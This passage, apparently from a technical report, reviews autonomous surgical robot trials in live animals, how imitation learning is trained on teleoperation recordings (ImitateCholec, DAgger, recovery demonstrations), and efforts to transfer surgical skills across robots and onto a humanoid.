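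Neither the Chinese text nor the two news reports give the number of actions. If MedBot counted as the Johns Hopkins team did, 88% could mean one failure in eight actions (six clips and two cuts) or two failures in all 17 tasks. Seven successes out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from 47% to more than 99%, even if the actions were independent, which they aren't in a single pig.

Whether an 88% success rate is reassuring also depends on the kinds of failure in the other 12%. A clip applier that stops short of the duct can move forward, but a cut in the wrong place is permanent.

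MedBot's figure also isn't comparable with STAR's 83%. Saeidi and colleagues counted the suturing that needed no adjustment by a person. MedBot's figure apparently leaves out actions that the robot got wrong and then fixed by itself, so it would be higher by STAR's method, perhaps 100%.

Several other things are missing from these accounts:

- who dissected the tissue and decided that it was safe to clip
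- who loaded the clips and changed the instruments
- whether the supervising surgeons ever took over
- how long the operation took and whether the pig bled
- what happened to the pig afterwards
- whether the team had tried the same thing on other animals before

It is also unclear which duct MedBot meant, because the Chinese text uses 胆管, the general word for a bile duct. MedBot most likely meant the cystic duct, but the text doesn't state that the robot removed a gallbladder.

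The Daily Tribune reports that MedBot trained Neuron, which has three billion parameters, on 23,000 surgical video clips. It doesn't mention whether the clips came with data on the matching instrument movements, which imitation learning normally needs.

MedBot was fairly careful in describing what the test meant. It stated that surgeons supervised throughout and could intervene at any stage, that the result was not evidence of safety or effectiveness in people, and that the system had not entered human trials. Firstpost nevertheless reported in its headline that the robot operated "without any human assistance". MedBot was less careful when it called the test the first time a surgical robot had completed a procedure autonomously, because STAR had joined bowel in live pigs almost four years earlier, with some help. The narrower claim in the Chinese text, that this was the first live-animal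 operation controlled by a large AI model, is more plausible.

There's no particular reason to think MedBot made anything up. But MedBot, a publicly traded company, chose which animal to announce, what counted as a step and which numbers to release, and no outside reviewer checked any of it. The Hong Kong team also used just one pig, so the two tests are equally weak as measures of reliability. However, the Hong Kong team had to describe its methods to reviewers, and other researchers can look for flaws in them. Until MedBot publishes something similar, the Toumai test is best treated as a credible report that a robot clipped and cut a duct in one live pig, under conditions nobody outside the company can assess.

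### Other live tests since then

Tuodao, another Chinese maker of surgical robots, announced a live-animal test on 30 January 2026. According to the Shanghai newsletter, its robot automatically held tissue with a grasper in one hand while sealing and cutting it with an electrically heated hook in the other. The model seems to have learned from recordings of experts, with images matched to movements. This task is closer to dissection than clipping is, and dissection is harder to automate. But the notice is even less detailed than MedBot's, as it doesn't give the species, the number of animals, the length of the task or a success rate.

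Yee and colleagues believe theirs was the first learned policy to use electrosurgery in a live animal. Tuodao announced its test about eight months earlier. If that announcement is right, Yee's group was second, though it was the first of the two to publish its method.

The newsletter also describes a more thoroughly tested system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which injects beneath the retina and into the blood vessels of the eye. Every injection succeeded in artificial eyes, excised pig eyes and the eyes of live animals. The average positioning error was 80% smaller than when doctors worked by hand and 55% smaller than when they teleoperated the robot. These figures suggest that teleoperation alone reduced the error of manual work by about 56%, so most of the improvement would come from the robot's steadiness and the rest from autonomy. An eye is also easier for a robot to work in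 than an abdomen, because it's small and the tissue inside it moves little.

Other groups have automated only the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs while a robot controlled the camera. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) used the phrase "AI autonomously guided" in a headline about a gallbladder removal with a magnetic robot called MARS. "Guided" could easily mean that the AI aimed the camera, so the headline isn't evidence that software did any of the cutting.

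A few machines already operate autonomously on people, within tight limits. Shahid and colleagues place AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue automatically after a surgeon has defined the plan, at level 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cites a first study in patients of a robotic tool that autonomously reaches the inner ear for a cochlear implant. Both tasks are narrow and unlike finding a duct in inflamed fat.

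### Beside the humanoid

| System | What it did alone in live animals | Who chose the step | Training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Most of the stitches joining two ends of bowel | Operator, from the software's plans | Mostly none; a network for detecting breathing | Four pigs, peer-reviewed |
| Hong Kong system, 2025 | Retraction, gauze picking, vessel clipping | Presumably a surgeon | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | One pig, peer-reviewed |
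| Toumai, 2025 | Clipping and cutting a bile duct | Software within the step, by the company's account | 23,000 video clips | One pig, company statement |
| Tuodao's robot, 2026 | Sealing and cutting with two instruments | Not stated | Apparently expert recordings | Number of animals not stated, company notice |
| San Diego humanoid, 2026 | No surgical task | Surgeon | None for the surgery | Two pigs, peer-reviewed |

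The humanoid completed far more of an operation than any of the autonomous systems because a surgeon made the decisions. When the pivot point drifted too far or the liver bled, people corrected the problem. No account of the autonomous systems describes software handling an unexpected bleed.

The San Diego operations are evidence that a humanoid's arms can work inside a breathing animal while a surgeon corrects them, but not that software could make those corrections. STAR worked without a surgeon's hands partly because its equipment measured positions so accurately, and it signaled for a new plan whenever the tissue moved by more than 3 mm. The humanoid's instrument tip was off by 10 mm when drawing a circle in a bench test.

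## How a teleoperated operation becomes training data

The control software for a teleoperated robot has to measure the surgeon's hand movements many times a second. The laboratory only has to save these measurements with the images the surgeon saw to have the data imitation learning needs, which is a record of how a skilled person chose to move in response to each image. When a surgeon uses hand-held instruments, video is the only record of those movements unless someone adds sensors.

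Another advantage of console demonstrations is that they contain only movements the robot can make, so the policy never has to copy something the robot's arms can't do.

The best public example is ImitateCholec, the collection of recordings used to train SRT-H. It contains about 20 hours of recordings, with over 18,000 demonstrations of the 17 clipping and cutting tasks on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. Hansen and colleagues released it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they give credit.

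### One recording

To record a demonstration of clipping the cystic duct, a person sits at a dVRK console, wearing a headset that shows the endoscope's 3D picture. Markings over the picture show where the tubes should be and where each instrument should start. The person presses a foot pedal to start recording, guides the clip applier to the duct, closes it and stops the recording. The average demonstration in ImitateCholec lasts about four seconds.

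Thirty times a second, the computer saves:

- two images from the endoscope and one from each wrist camera
- the position and orientation of each instrument tip relative to the endoscope, as seven numbers
- how far the jaws are open
- the angles of the arm joints

It saves both the actual and target values for the tips, jaws and joints. The difference matters because a robot lags behind its operator. The humanoid's hand moved 156 ms after the operator's, or nearly five images later at this rate. If engineers paired each image with the robot's actual movement, they would teach the policy to react late. The target value is closer to what the operator chose at that moment.

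### Clocks and recording tools

The cameras and the robot's sensors usually have separate clocks, so someone has to match each movement to the right image. Hansen and colleagues recorded everything at the same time but without a shared clock or trigger, and they acknowledge they can't guarantee an exact match.

By their own figures, the clip applier typically moved about 1.7 mm between images at the fastest moment of a recording. If the images were three frames out of step with the movements, the recorded position could be wrong by about 5 mm at that moment. The instruments move much more slowly most of the time, and SRT-H worked, so the mismatch can't have been disastrous.

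Better hardware can almost eliminate the problem. *MV-dVRK* (2026) describes a dVRK with three stereo endoscopes. One electrical trigger exposes all six image sensors at once, and the cameras' timestamps agree to within microseconds.

Most laboratories rely on software instead. Mazza, Rodriguez and Speidel (2026), in *Sensorium*, present a free program for recording, aligning and labelling surgical data. They first synchronise the clocks of all their computers over the network. For an image taken at time *t*, the program then searches the robot's samples, taken at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and picks the sample *j* that makes this gap smallest:

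| *t* − *tⱼ* |

The program rejects a recording if the gap between an image and the nearest sample of the robot's position is larger than a limit the user has set. In 12 sets of recordings, the median gap was never more than 8.6 ms, but this probably reflects the sampling rate more than the accuracy of the clocks. If a robot reports its position 30 times a second, the nearest sample is always within about 17 ms of the image, and half the time it is within about 8 ms.

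Mazza and colleagues used the program to make 1,516 recordings, about 13 hours in total, on a research robot that also maintains its pivot in software. At least 284 of these, lasting 2 hours and 41 minutes, came from live pigs. Before each recording, the program checks that every required sensor is working, which is valuable when the team can't repeat the operation.

Mazza and colleagues describe two other recent tools. SurgSync records movements and stereo video in a similar way, but its developers built it around the dVRK. MiDAS is for robots whose movement data researchers can't access. It estimates the movements from outside, using magnetic trackers, a depth camera and sensors on the foot pedals.

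### Tasks, labels and rehearsed cuts

Training a policy to follow instructions requires recordings labeled by task. Labeling took almost no work in ImitateCholec because the team recorded every task separately and used the folder name as the label. Corrections needed more detailed labels, such as "move right arm to the right", which *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports were added by annotators. For a continuous recording of a real operation, someone would have to mark where each task begins and ends.

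The team also recorded each task many times on the same organ, about 23 times on average (13,188 ordinary demonstrations divided by 34 organs and 17 tasks). They could repeat the clipping and cutting only because they didn't lock a clip or cut the tube until the last repetition. Before that, they used clips with a disabled latch, which closed around the tube without locking, and stopped the scissors before they cut.

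With six clips and two cuts per organ, the collection can contain at most 204 clips that locked and 68 real cuts. For the rehearsed cuts, the team edited the recorded jaw angle to show the jaws closing completely. SRT-H therefore learned to close its scissors largely from these edited angles, paired with images of tubes that stayed whole. It still cut all 16 tubes in its test, so the shortcut was good enough for a simple motion like closing the jaws. It would be less suitable for dissection, where the next movement depends on how the tissue has just parted.

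Hansen and colleagues reviewed every demonstration, trimmed the irrelevant beginnings and ends, and checked the movement data for sudden jumps. They examined the 20 shortest and 20 longest demonstrations more closely. Some flaws remain. One wrist camera was upside down for the second organ, and another was at varying angles from the third to the ninth. From the ninth organ on, the pull on the gallbladder's neck counts as part of the first task instead of the second. Anyone who trains on the collection has to correct for these changes.

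Two research assistants without clinical jobs operated the console after a surgical resident trained them. One of them recorded 94% of the demonstrations, so SRT-H mostly imitates one well-practised non-surgeon. That may have made training easier, since one person tends to do a task the same way each time, but it also gave the policy little opportunity to learn from different techniques.

### The training objective

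As a formula, training looks for the policy π that minimises:

(1/*N*) × Σ ℓ(π(*oᵢ*), *aᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of recorded moments, *oᵢ* is what the cameras and sensors recorded at moment *i*, and *aᵢ* is the movement the person made next. π(*oᵢ*) is the movement the policy would make given the same recorded data, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the two movements. The best policy is the one whose movements differ least, on average, from the person's in the same situations.

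One common penalty adds up the absolute differences. If the person moved the tip 3 mm to the left and the policy's output is 2 mm to the left and 1 mm up, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. *SutureBot* used this penalty for two of the four models it compared. When a policy plans two seconds of movement at a time, as SRT-H does, *aᵢ* is a sequence of about 60 small movements.

The formula has no term for whether the clip ended up on the duct. A 1 mm error gets the same penalty in empty space as at the edge of an artery, unless the engineers weight some moments more heavily.

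### Seventeen hours of video

Training requires the recorded movements *aᵢ* because it compares the policy's output with them. Press reports often left these movements out. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reported that the scientists had trained SRT-H on 17 hours of video with descriptive subtitles. The recordings also included the position, rotation and jaw opening of each instrument. The robot learned from what people's hands did at a console, rather than by watching operations and working out how to copy them. Hansen and colleagues point out that well-known collections of gallbladder videos lack these movements, so they made their own collection.

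The 17-hour figure also differs from the size of the public collection. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* likewise gives 17 hours, and roughly 16,000 sequences. Hansen and colleagues list 18,343 demonstrations (13,188 ordinary and 5,155 recovery), with recording times totaling 21.4 hours. On the SRT-H project page, Kim and colleagues give about 18,000.

None of them explains the gap. Both sets of figures refer to 34 organs, so the team doesn't seem to have added organs later. It may have kept some demonstrations out of training for testing the policy, which is standard practice. But the lower figures include 87% of the demonstrations and only 79% of the hours, so the team may also have trimmed the recordings differently or filtered out some of the longer ones. The discrepancy makes little difference to what the policy could have learned.

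### Why small errors grow

The objective averages over situations in the recordings. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explicitly defines this average over the states the expert visits, where a state is the robot's situation at a given moment. Once the policy controls the robot, its own movements determine which states come next. If the robot drifts 5 mm to one side of the duct, the policy gets images unlike any in the recordings, because the person never drifted that far. The next movement is then likely to be worse.

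Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In a simplified version of their argument, the policy makes *T* decisions in a row and has a probability ε of making a mistake at each one while it is still in familiar states. In the worst case, it never gets back on track after its first mistake, so every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at the first decision then spoils all *T* decisions, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad decisions is at most:

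ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each decision, this limit is 2.1 bad decisions for a task of 20 decisions and 8.2 for a task of 40. The limit grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If the policy always recovered immediately, the expected number of bad decisions would be 0.2 for the shorter task and 0.4 for the longer one.

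This adds to the difficulty of completing 17 tasks in a row, because an early error makes later ones more likely.

Making fewer decisions can reduce the problem. A four-second demonstration has about 120 time steps, but a policy that carries out 20 steps before it takes in new images makes only six decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that engineers often justify long sequences of movements this way. But the robot can't react during each sequence, so long sequences are a poor choice if the duct is moving with the pig's breathing.

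The formula gives a worst case, and real policies often do better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that under favourable conditions, errors in plain imitation can also grow only in proportion to task length. Many experiments have found an advantage for methods in which an expert helps during training, but the paper suggests that some of this advantage may be unrelated to task length.

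### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard remedy, known as DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
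4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The policy then learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so the limit on its errors can grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

According to *How To Guide Your Learner*, the errors have to be recoverable, meaning that a single wrong action reduces performance by at most a fixed amount μ if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The limit is then proportional to μ × *T*. Without such a condition, asking the expert brings no improvement in the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

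In surgery, μ is small when a clip applier stops short of the duct and very large when a cut is made in the wrong place. The theory therefore gives reason for optimism about grasping and positioning, but almost none about cutting.

DAgger is also awkward to use on tissue, because the team has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes, and it's hard for a surgeon to look at an image and specify the exact movement they would have made. Kim and colleagues used DAgger only for SRT-H's high-level policy, where the expert answers with a short phrase instead of a movement.

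### Recovery demonstrations

For the movements themselves, the Johns Hopkins team used an easier substitute, demonstrations in which a person corrected a deliberately misplaced instrument. These recovery demonstrations make up 28% of ImitateCholec.

Adding recovery demonstrations leaves the training objective the same, but the average now covers states that a careful operator would never visit. If the clip applier drifts 8 mm past the duct, for example, ordinary demonstrations don't show the policy what to do. Recovery demonstrations provide similar images paired with a movement back towards the duct.

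The recovery recordings in ImitateCholec begin with the instrument already out of place, because a policy trained on the movement into the bad position would also learn to make the mistake. For the same reason, when a mistake happens by accident during a real operation, an engineer should keep the surgeon's correction and cut out or mark the error that came before it.

In DAgger, the expert corrects mistakes the policy has actually made, whereas for ImitateCholec people had to guess which mistakes a policy would make. *SutureBot*, whose team includes several of the same researchers, took an intermediate approach. It trained a first policy, ran it to find its common failures, and then recorded recoveries from them. Of its 1,890 suturing demonstrations, 454 (24%) are recoveries.

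It's hard to tell how much the recovery recordings contributed to SRT-H's success, because none of the team's four ablations seems to have removed only those recordings. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was needed, but only 70% of the time about which of 18 corrections to make. A wrong correction usually does little harm if the system can replace it three seconds later.

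Every recovery in ImitateCholec also starts from a misplaced instrument, so the collection has no examples of how to respond to a torn duct or a bleeding artery. Live operations would provide some, but only when these injuries happened by accident.

### What the pig operations yielded

The reported console times for the San Diego operations total 88 minutes, or about 84 without the clipping done by hand. At 30 images a second, 84 minutes would give about 150,000 moments to learn from, compared with 2.3 million in ImitateCholec.

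The lack of repetition is a bigger problem than the short total time. At Johns Hopkins, a research assistant could practice the same clip 23 times on one organ, but a surgeon can dissect a live pig's gallbladder only once. Engineers could divide the 84 minutes into more than a thousand four-second pieces, but they would all come from one surgeon and two animals, and consecutive pieces would look much alike.

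A recording of a senior surgeon dissecting live tissue would be useful to many laboratories, even if it's much too short to train a reliable policy, because such content is rare. ImitateCholec, for example, contains no dissection, breathing or bleeding, and none of its demonstrators were surgeons.

The team's training-box experiments could have produced more data from the humanoid than the operations did. Participants spent almost two hours in total using the humanoid for the peg transfer. The ring transfer added at least 45 minutes, even if only a third of each participant's six trials used the humanoid. Much of this data would show people struggling with an unfamiliar robot, so it would need heavy filtering.

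It isn't clear what data the team saved. The console and the robot exchanged data through ROS 2, a common software framework for robots that *Sensorium* can record from directly, so logging the movements would have taken little extra effort, but Liang and colleagues don't mention doing it. Their data availability statement covers only code. *Laparoscopic Humanoid Code* (Liang, 2025) is a single 80.5 MB file on the public repository Zenodo, far too small to hold the images from both operations. The study also includes two videos, one of which shows the operations in detail.

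The table sets out which signals a policy could have learned from if the team did log everything that passed through its system.

| Signal | Available from the pig operations? |
|---|---|
| 3D video from inside the abdomen | Yes |
| Surgeon's hand movements and use of the pedal | Yes, they passed through the control software |
| Target position and angle of each instrument tip | Yes, the software calculated them |
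| Target jaw angle | Yes |
| Angles of the robot's arm joints | Yes |
| Actual position of the tip | Only as an estimate, with errors of several millimetres or more |
| Position of the camera | Probably not, as an assistant held it |
| Wrist-camera images | No such cameras described |
| Force on the tissue | No sensor described |
| Retraction by the assistant | On video only |
| Clipping the duct and closing the artery | On video only |

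The camera may be the most troublesome gap. In ImitateCholec, a robot arm held the endoscope, so the computer could express every movement relative to the picture, with "left" always meaning left on the screen. In San Diego, an assistant moved the camera by hand. When the assistant turned it, the same movement of the robot's arm would have appeared in a different direction in the image. Liang and colleagues don't describe tracking the camera. Engineers could try to work out its position afterwards from how the instruments look in the video, but this would add another source of error.

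A policy can learn relative movements, as SRT-H did, which makes the poor estimate of the tip's position less of a problem. But some recordings would be misleading, such as any in which an arm reached its limit and the instrument moved unexpectedly. Someone would have to find and remove these moments.

ImitateCholec has no force data either, so a policy can learn clipping without it. Dissection is more demanding because the right force for pulling on a membrane depends on how much the membrane resists. A surgeon can partly judge that resistance from how the tissue stretches on screen, and a policy might learn to do the same. According to Mazza and colleagues, researchers have already used *Sensorium* recordings to train models that estimate force from images.

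The missing clips can't be recovered this way, because the control software had no movement to record. A policy trained on these two operations would have no demonstration of the step that SRT-H automated.

The San Diego team doesn't appear to have published any policy trained on the operations. Liang and colleagues plan to test "more autonomous tasks". In UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now*, Michael Yip argued that foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, are the way to autonomous robotic surgery. If that works, a short surgical recording could be more useful, because the model wouldn't have to learn everything from it.

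The evidence from suturing is mixed so far. *SutureBot* compared π₀, a model with broad training of this kind, with a simpler model that learned only from the suturing demonstrations. With marks showing where the needle should go, the simpler model drove it through the wound in nine of ten attempts and π₀ in six. The simpler model then pulled the needle free in seven of ten attempts, and π₀ in two. Ten attempts are few, but the result suggests broad training doesn't automatically make up for scarce surgical data.

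Yip also told UC San Diego that one of the team's goals is an autonomous surgical assistant. The pig operations would provide poor training data for that, because nearly all the humanoid's recorded movements were the lead surgeon's, and a person did most of the assisting by hand.

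## Moving learned skills onto a humanoid

The San Diego recordings come from one surgeon and two pigs, so training a humanoid to perform surgery by itself will require demonstrations from elsewhere. Most available demonstrations were recorded on da Vincis or other robots built for surgery. A policy trained on one of these robots can't simply be run on a G1, because their arms and instruments differ from a humanoid's and their positioning errors follow a different pattern.

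### What could carry over

Some parts of a surgical skill depend little on the robot. Recognising the cystic duct depends on the endoscope's picture, and the order of steps depends on the operation. The plain-English instructions from SRT-H's high-level policy mean the same whichever robot carries them out.

The path of the instrument tip could partly carry over from a da Vinci to a G1. With any robot, the open jaws of a clip applier have to end up on either side of the duct. But a da Vinci may take a path that the G1's arms are too short or too slow to follow.

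Joint commands don't carry over at all, because the two robots have different joints and the humanoid also has to bend a handle. Calibration doesn't carry over even between two units of the same robot. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on many surgical robots but gave each robot configuration its own output layer, because cables stretch and wear differently on each machine.

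Even software that only recognises the phases of an operation transfers less well than one might expect. Yee and colleagues' software for recognising the four phases of an appendix removal did about as well as random guessing with a different endoscope. Nelson and colleagues' model for labelling the phases of human gallbladder removals was right about 65% of the time on new recordings from the same type of robot.

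### Relative actions

In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, the predecessor of SRT-H, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained directly on positions calculated from the dVRK's imprecise joint readings often failed. They instead used relative actions, which specify a change from the instrument's current position. SRT-H also uses relative actions.

*SurgiPose* (2025) describes the hybrid-relative version, which later work adopted. This version measures changes in the instrument's position in the endoscope's frame of reference, so "left" means left in the picture, and measures rotations from the instrument's current orientation. According to the project page for *Surgical Robot Transformer*, policies using this or another relative formulation performed well, while those using absolute positions failed.

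The arithmetic is simple. If the software's estimate of the tip's position is wrong by some amount at the start of a movement and by another amount at the end, then:

estimated movement = true movement + (error at the end − error at the start)

*Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the inaccuracy to the set-up joints, which staff use to position the arms and which have only simple sensors. These joints stay still during the operation, so their error is nearly constant and relative actions cancel almost all of it.

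The humanoid's errors are less convenient. In the bench test, its tip was off by about 10 mm on a circle with a 40 mm radius, or 26% of the radius, and that error must have varied around the circle. If every movement missed by 26% of its length, which is a pessimistic assumption, a policy aiming for a duct 40 mm away would miss by 10.4 mm. A second movement, based on a new image, would reduce the miss to 2.7 mm, and a third would reduce it to 0.7 mm. Relative actions with frequent new images could therefore correct even a large error, provided the duct stays still and the images show the remaining distance correctly.

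They would help less where the path itself matters. A 10 mm stroke to free the gallbladder from the liver could end 2.6 mm too deep before the next image arrives, and by then the liver would already be bleeding.

A drifting pivot is even harder to handle. Because of the lever effect, a 1 mm shift of the trocar can move the tip by about 3 mm even if the robot's hand doesn't move. A policy could use the endoscope image to bring the tip back. But the endoscope doesn't show the outside of the abdominal wall, so the policy could keep the tip on target while the shaft strained the wall. Only the robot's own control software, with a good estimate of the pivot, can prevent this.

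Relative actions also require an estimate of which way the camera is pointing. If the estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, a 10 mm movement ends 1.7 mm from where it should. An assistant held the camera by hand in San Diego, so an autonomous version would need a way to track it.

### Pooling data from many robots

In April 2026, Nelson and colleagues published the largest attempt so far to share skills between surgical robots. More than 50 institutions contributed 119 datasets, with 780 hours of video and matching movement data from 20 kinds of robot. ImitateCholec, previously the largest public collection from a single surgical robot, has about 20 hours.

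Most of the new material comes from operations on people. CMR Surgical contributed 489 hours recorded with its Versius robot, including 80 hours of gallbladder removals, which should contain the dissection that ImitateCholec lacks. Only 3 hours come from live animals. UC San Diego contributed dVRK recordings, and Michael Yip is a co-author, but none of the robots named as data sources is a humanoid.

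The team used 601 hours of real surgical recordings to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It started from GR00T N1.6, one of a family of models that Nvidia developed for humanoid robots. The training process had three features meant to help with transfer:

- All the robots' movements became relative movements of the instrument tip, so the model didn't have to learn how each arm works.
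- Each robot configuration had its own output layer, which converted the shared model's result into movements for that configuration.
- Versius recordings made up at most 20% of the training steps, so that one robot wouldn't dominate.

The main test was a suturing benchmark on a silicone pad with five consecutive tasks: picking up the needle, handing it over, driving it through the wound, pulling it out and tying a knot. GR00T-H completed the whole sequence in 5 of 20 attempts. The three other models, including GR00T N1.6 without the surgical training, never completed it. Most of the difference arose in driving the needle through the wound. GR00T-H got past that task in 12 attempts, and the other models did so in at most 4.

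With five successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and the difference from zero is only just statistically significant. But the advantage of pooled training is probably real, because GR00T-H also did better on separate tasks with an unfamiliar wound and lighting. It averaged 54% on those tasks, compared with 30% for GR00T N1.6 and 5% for ACT, a smaller model that learned only from the suturing demonstrations.

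The other headline figure is a 64% average success rate across the steps of a 29-step suturing sequence on pork belly. The team tested each step separately, ten times, so the robot never had to complete the whole sequence. It succeeded every time at picking up the needle and tying knots, but only two or three times in ten at cutting the thread. Ten steps that the paper lists as weaker had success rates from 20% to 80%. If a robot had to complete those ten in a row without retrying, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed about once in 4,500 tries.

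The most relevant result for a humanoid is how much of its own data a robot needs. Before testing GR00T-H on each robot, the team fine-tuned it on demonstrations from that robot: about six hours for the dVRK, five for the Versius and 22 minutes for MIRA, a small surgical robot that only had to pick up a needle. GR00T-H did significantly better overall than GR00T N1.6 across the three robots. The San Diego operations produced more than 22 minutes of recorded movement, but dissecting a gallbladder is much harder than picking up a needle.

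All three robots were also built for surgery. Yee and colleagues tried GR00T-H on general-purpose arms holding ordinary laparoscopic instruments, a setup closer to the humanoid's. In their simulator, none of 24 saved versions of the fine-tuned model ever closed the jaws on tissue. GR00T-H was a baseline in someone else's study, and unlike the winning policy it didn't receive the current phase as an input, so the result may understate what it can do. The result is still a reason not to assume that skills pooled from surgical robots will transfer easily to other arms.

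The same collection produced a simulator, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator. It takes one image and 12 planned movements and generates the next 12 images, then continues from the last image. Engineers can use this kind of model to compare versions of a policy before trying any on a robot, and the team used a similar one while developing GR00T-H.

It covers nine kinds of robot, so a humanoid would need recordings of its own in the training mix. The images stay closer to reality for training pads than for tissue. The tests compared pixels, which doesn't establish that the instruments are in the right place. The recordings show mostly successful attempts, so a simulator trained on them may be least reliable when a policy makes a mistake, which is when engineers most need it.

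### Learning from ordinary video

Surgical video is plentiful but usually comes without a record of the instruments' movements. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates those movements from the video. The software draws a 3D model of the instrument over each image and adjusts the model's position and angle until it matches the instrument in the picture. It then uses the change in position and angle from one image to the next as the action.

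These estimates are rough, with average position errors of 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for curved scissors. Relative actions help here too, because an error that stays the same between images cancels out.

The team mixed the resulting clips with accurate recordings made on artificial tissue, then tested three models on a dVRK. One of the tasks was cutting a duct or artery that already had clips on it. On excised tissue, the robot made the right cut without harming anything else in this many of 20 attempts:

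| Model | Normal tissue, no video | Normal tissue, with video | Abnormal tissue, no video | Abnormal tissue, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| π₀ | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 4 | 11 | 5 | 10 |

"Abnormal" means that the duct and artery had swapped places or weren't fully dissected. Policies trained only on artificial tissue sometimes targeted the wrong tube, but less often after the team added video.

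In a second task, picking up a needle, the team tested whether the estimated movements mattered or whether seeing real tissue was enough. Adding the video with its movements improved success on tissue by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when every movement was set to zero. The estimated movements were therefore useful even though they were several millimetres off. Doubling the number of recordings on artificial tissue made the policies slightly worse on real tissue.

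The cutting result is weaker evidence for learning from ordinary surgical video than it appears. The cutting clips came from ImitateCholec, which was recorded on a laboratory dVRK and shows excised pig gallbladders much like the ones in the test. The needle task is a better test because its clips came mainly from other public collections of da Vinci video, and the gains there were smaller. Chen and colleagues also ran everything on the same dVRK and acknowledge that they didn't test transfer between robots.

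*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses video without estimating movements from it. The system is a world-action model, which predicts the next images and the robot's next movements together. It first learns from surgical video how scenes change, then learns from recorded demonstrations which movements cause those changes. Only the second stage needs robot data, which makes the approach attractive for a humanoid with few recordings.

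With the same 10,000 demonstrations, pretraining on video raised average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%. The largest gains were 22 points on a two-armed peg transfer and 20 on a one-armed version. Part of the gain depends on when training stopped. In a separate test of training length, the model pretrained on video reached 86% after 80,000 steps and then fell to 34% at 120,000, while the model without video pretraining rose to 79% by 160,000. Comparing each model's best result reduces a lead of about 20 points to 7.

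The tasks involved pegs and needles, with no tissue to deform or bleed. The system also outputs absolute positions. These work in a simulator, where the robot's position is known exactly, but they failed on the real dVRK. A version for the humanoid would probably have to use relative actions instead.

### Sensors on hand-held instruments

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues described a small device that clips onto the shaft of an ordinary laparoscopic instrument. They used it to collect demonstrations without a robot. Most operations still offer no other way to collect such data, since about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in the US sample they cite (2012–2019) used hand-held instruments.

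A rigid instrument in a trocar can move in only four ways, so the device needs few sensors. A motion sensor measures how the shaft tilts and spins. A light-based distance sensor measures how far the device is from the trocar, and subtracting this from the length of shaft between device and tip gives the insertion depth. A magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. In tests against a precise robot arm, the depth was accurate to 1.36 mm. When the team tried to locate the shaft from video instead, the typical error was 10.7 mm.

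The timing of the device's readings mattered as much as their accuracy. In the first version, the depth reading arrived about 350 ms late and the angles only about 25 ms late. The team measured each delay and shifted each signal back by that amount. In simulation, the policy trained on corrected data lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts, compared with 19% without the correction. Yet the policy trained on uncorrected data reproduced its recorded demonstrations slightly more accurately, so anyone choosing by the usual training score would have picked the worse policy.

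For the live test, the policy learned from 135 minutes of demonstrations, 849 in total, that surgeons had performed on four rabbits. It then controlled two FR3s, which are general-purpose robot arms, in tests on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to set each phase: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument and cutting. The recognition software was supposed to choose the phase, but it had failed in an earlier test on a dead rabbit.

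The policy removed the appendix in three rabbits, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds. Between key presses it chose every movement and requested the cutting current. The current could flow only if several other conditions held, including closed jaws and a switch under the operator's control. In the fourth rabbit, an arm started too close to its joint limits, so a safety system stopped it before the policy acted, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

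This is level 2 autonomy, because the surgeon started each phase. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 19% to 99%. Even so, it's the closest precedent for an autonomous humanoid surgeon, because the FR3 arms weren't built for surgery, held standard instruments, and relied on software to keep the instruments pivoting at the trocars. The policy's movements were relative to the instrument tip, so the trocar positions didn't have to match those in the demonstrations. In principle, surgeons could use such devices to record thousands of operations for training a humanoid, without the humanoid being present.

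The humanoid's ArtiSential forceps has a tip that bends in two directions, but the device doesn't measure the bending. Engineers could add sensors to its handle, but they would then need recordings from surgeons who use this unusual instrument, because recordings from rigid instruments contain no examples of when or how to bend the tip.

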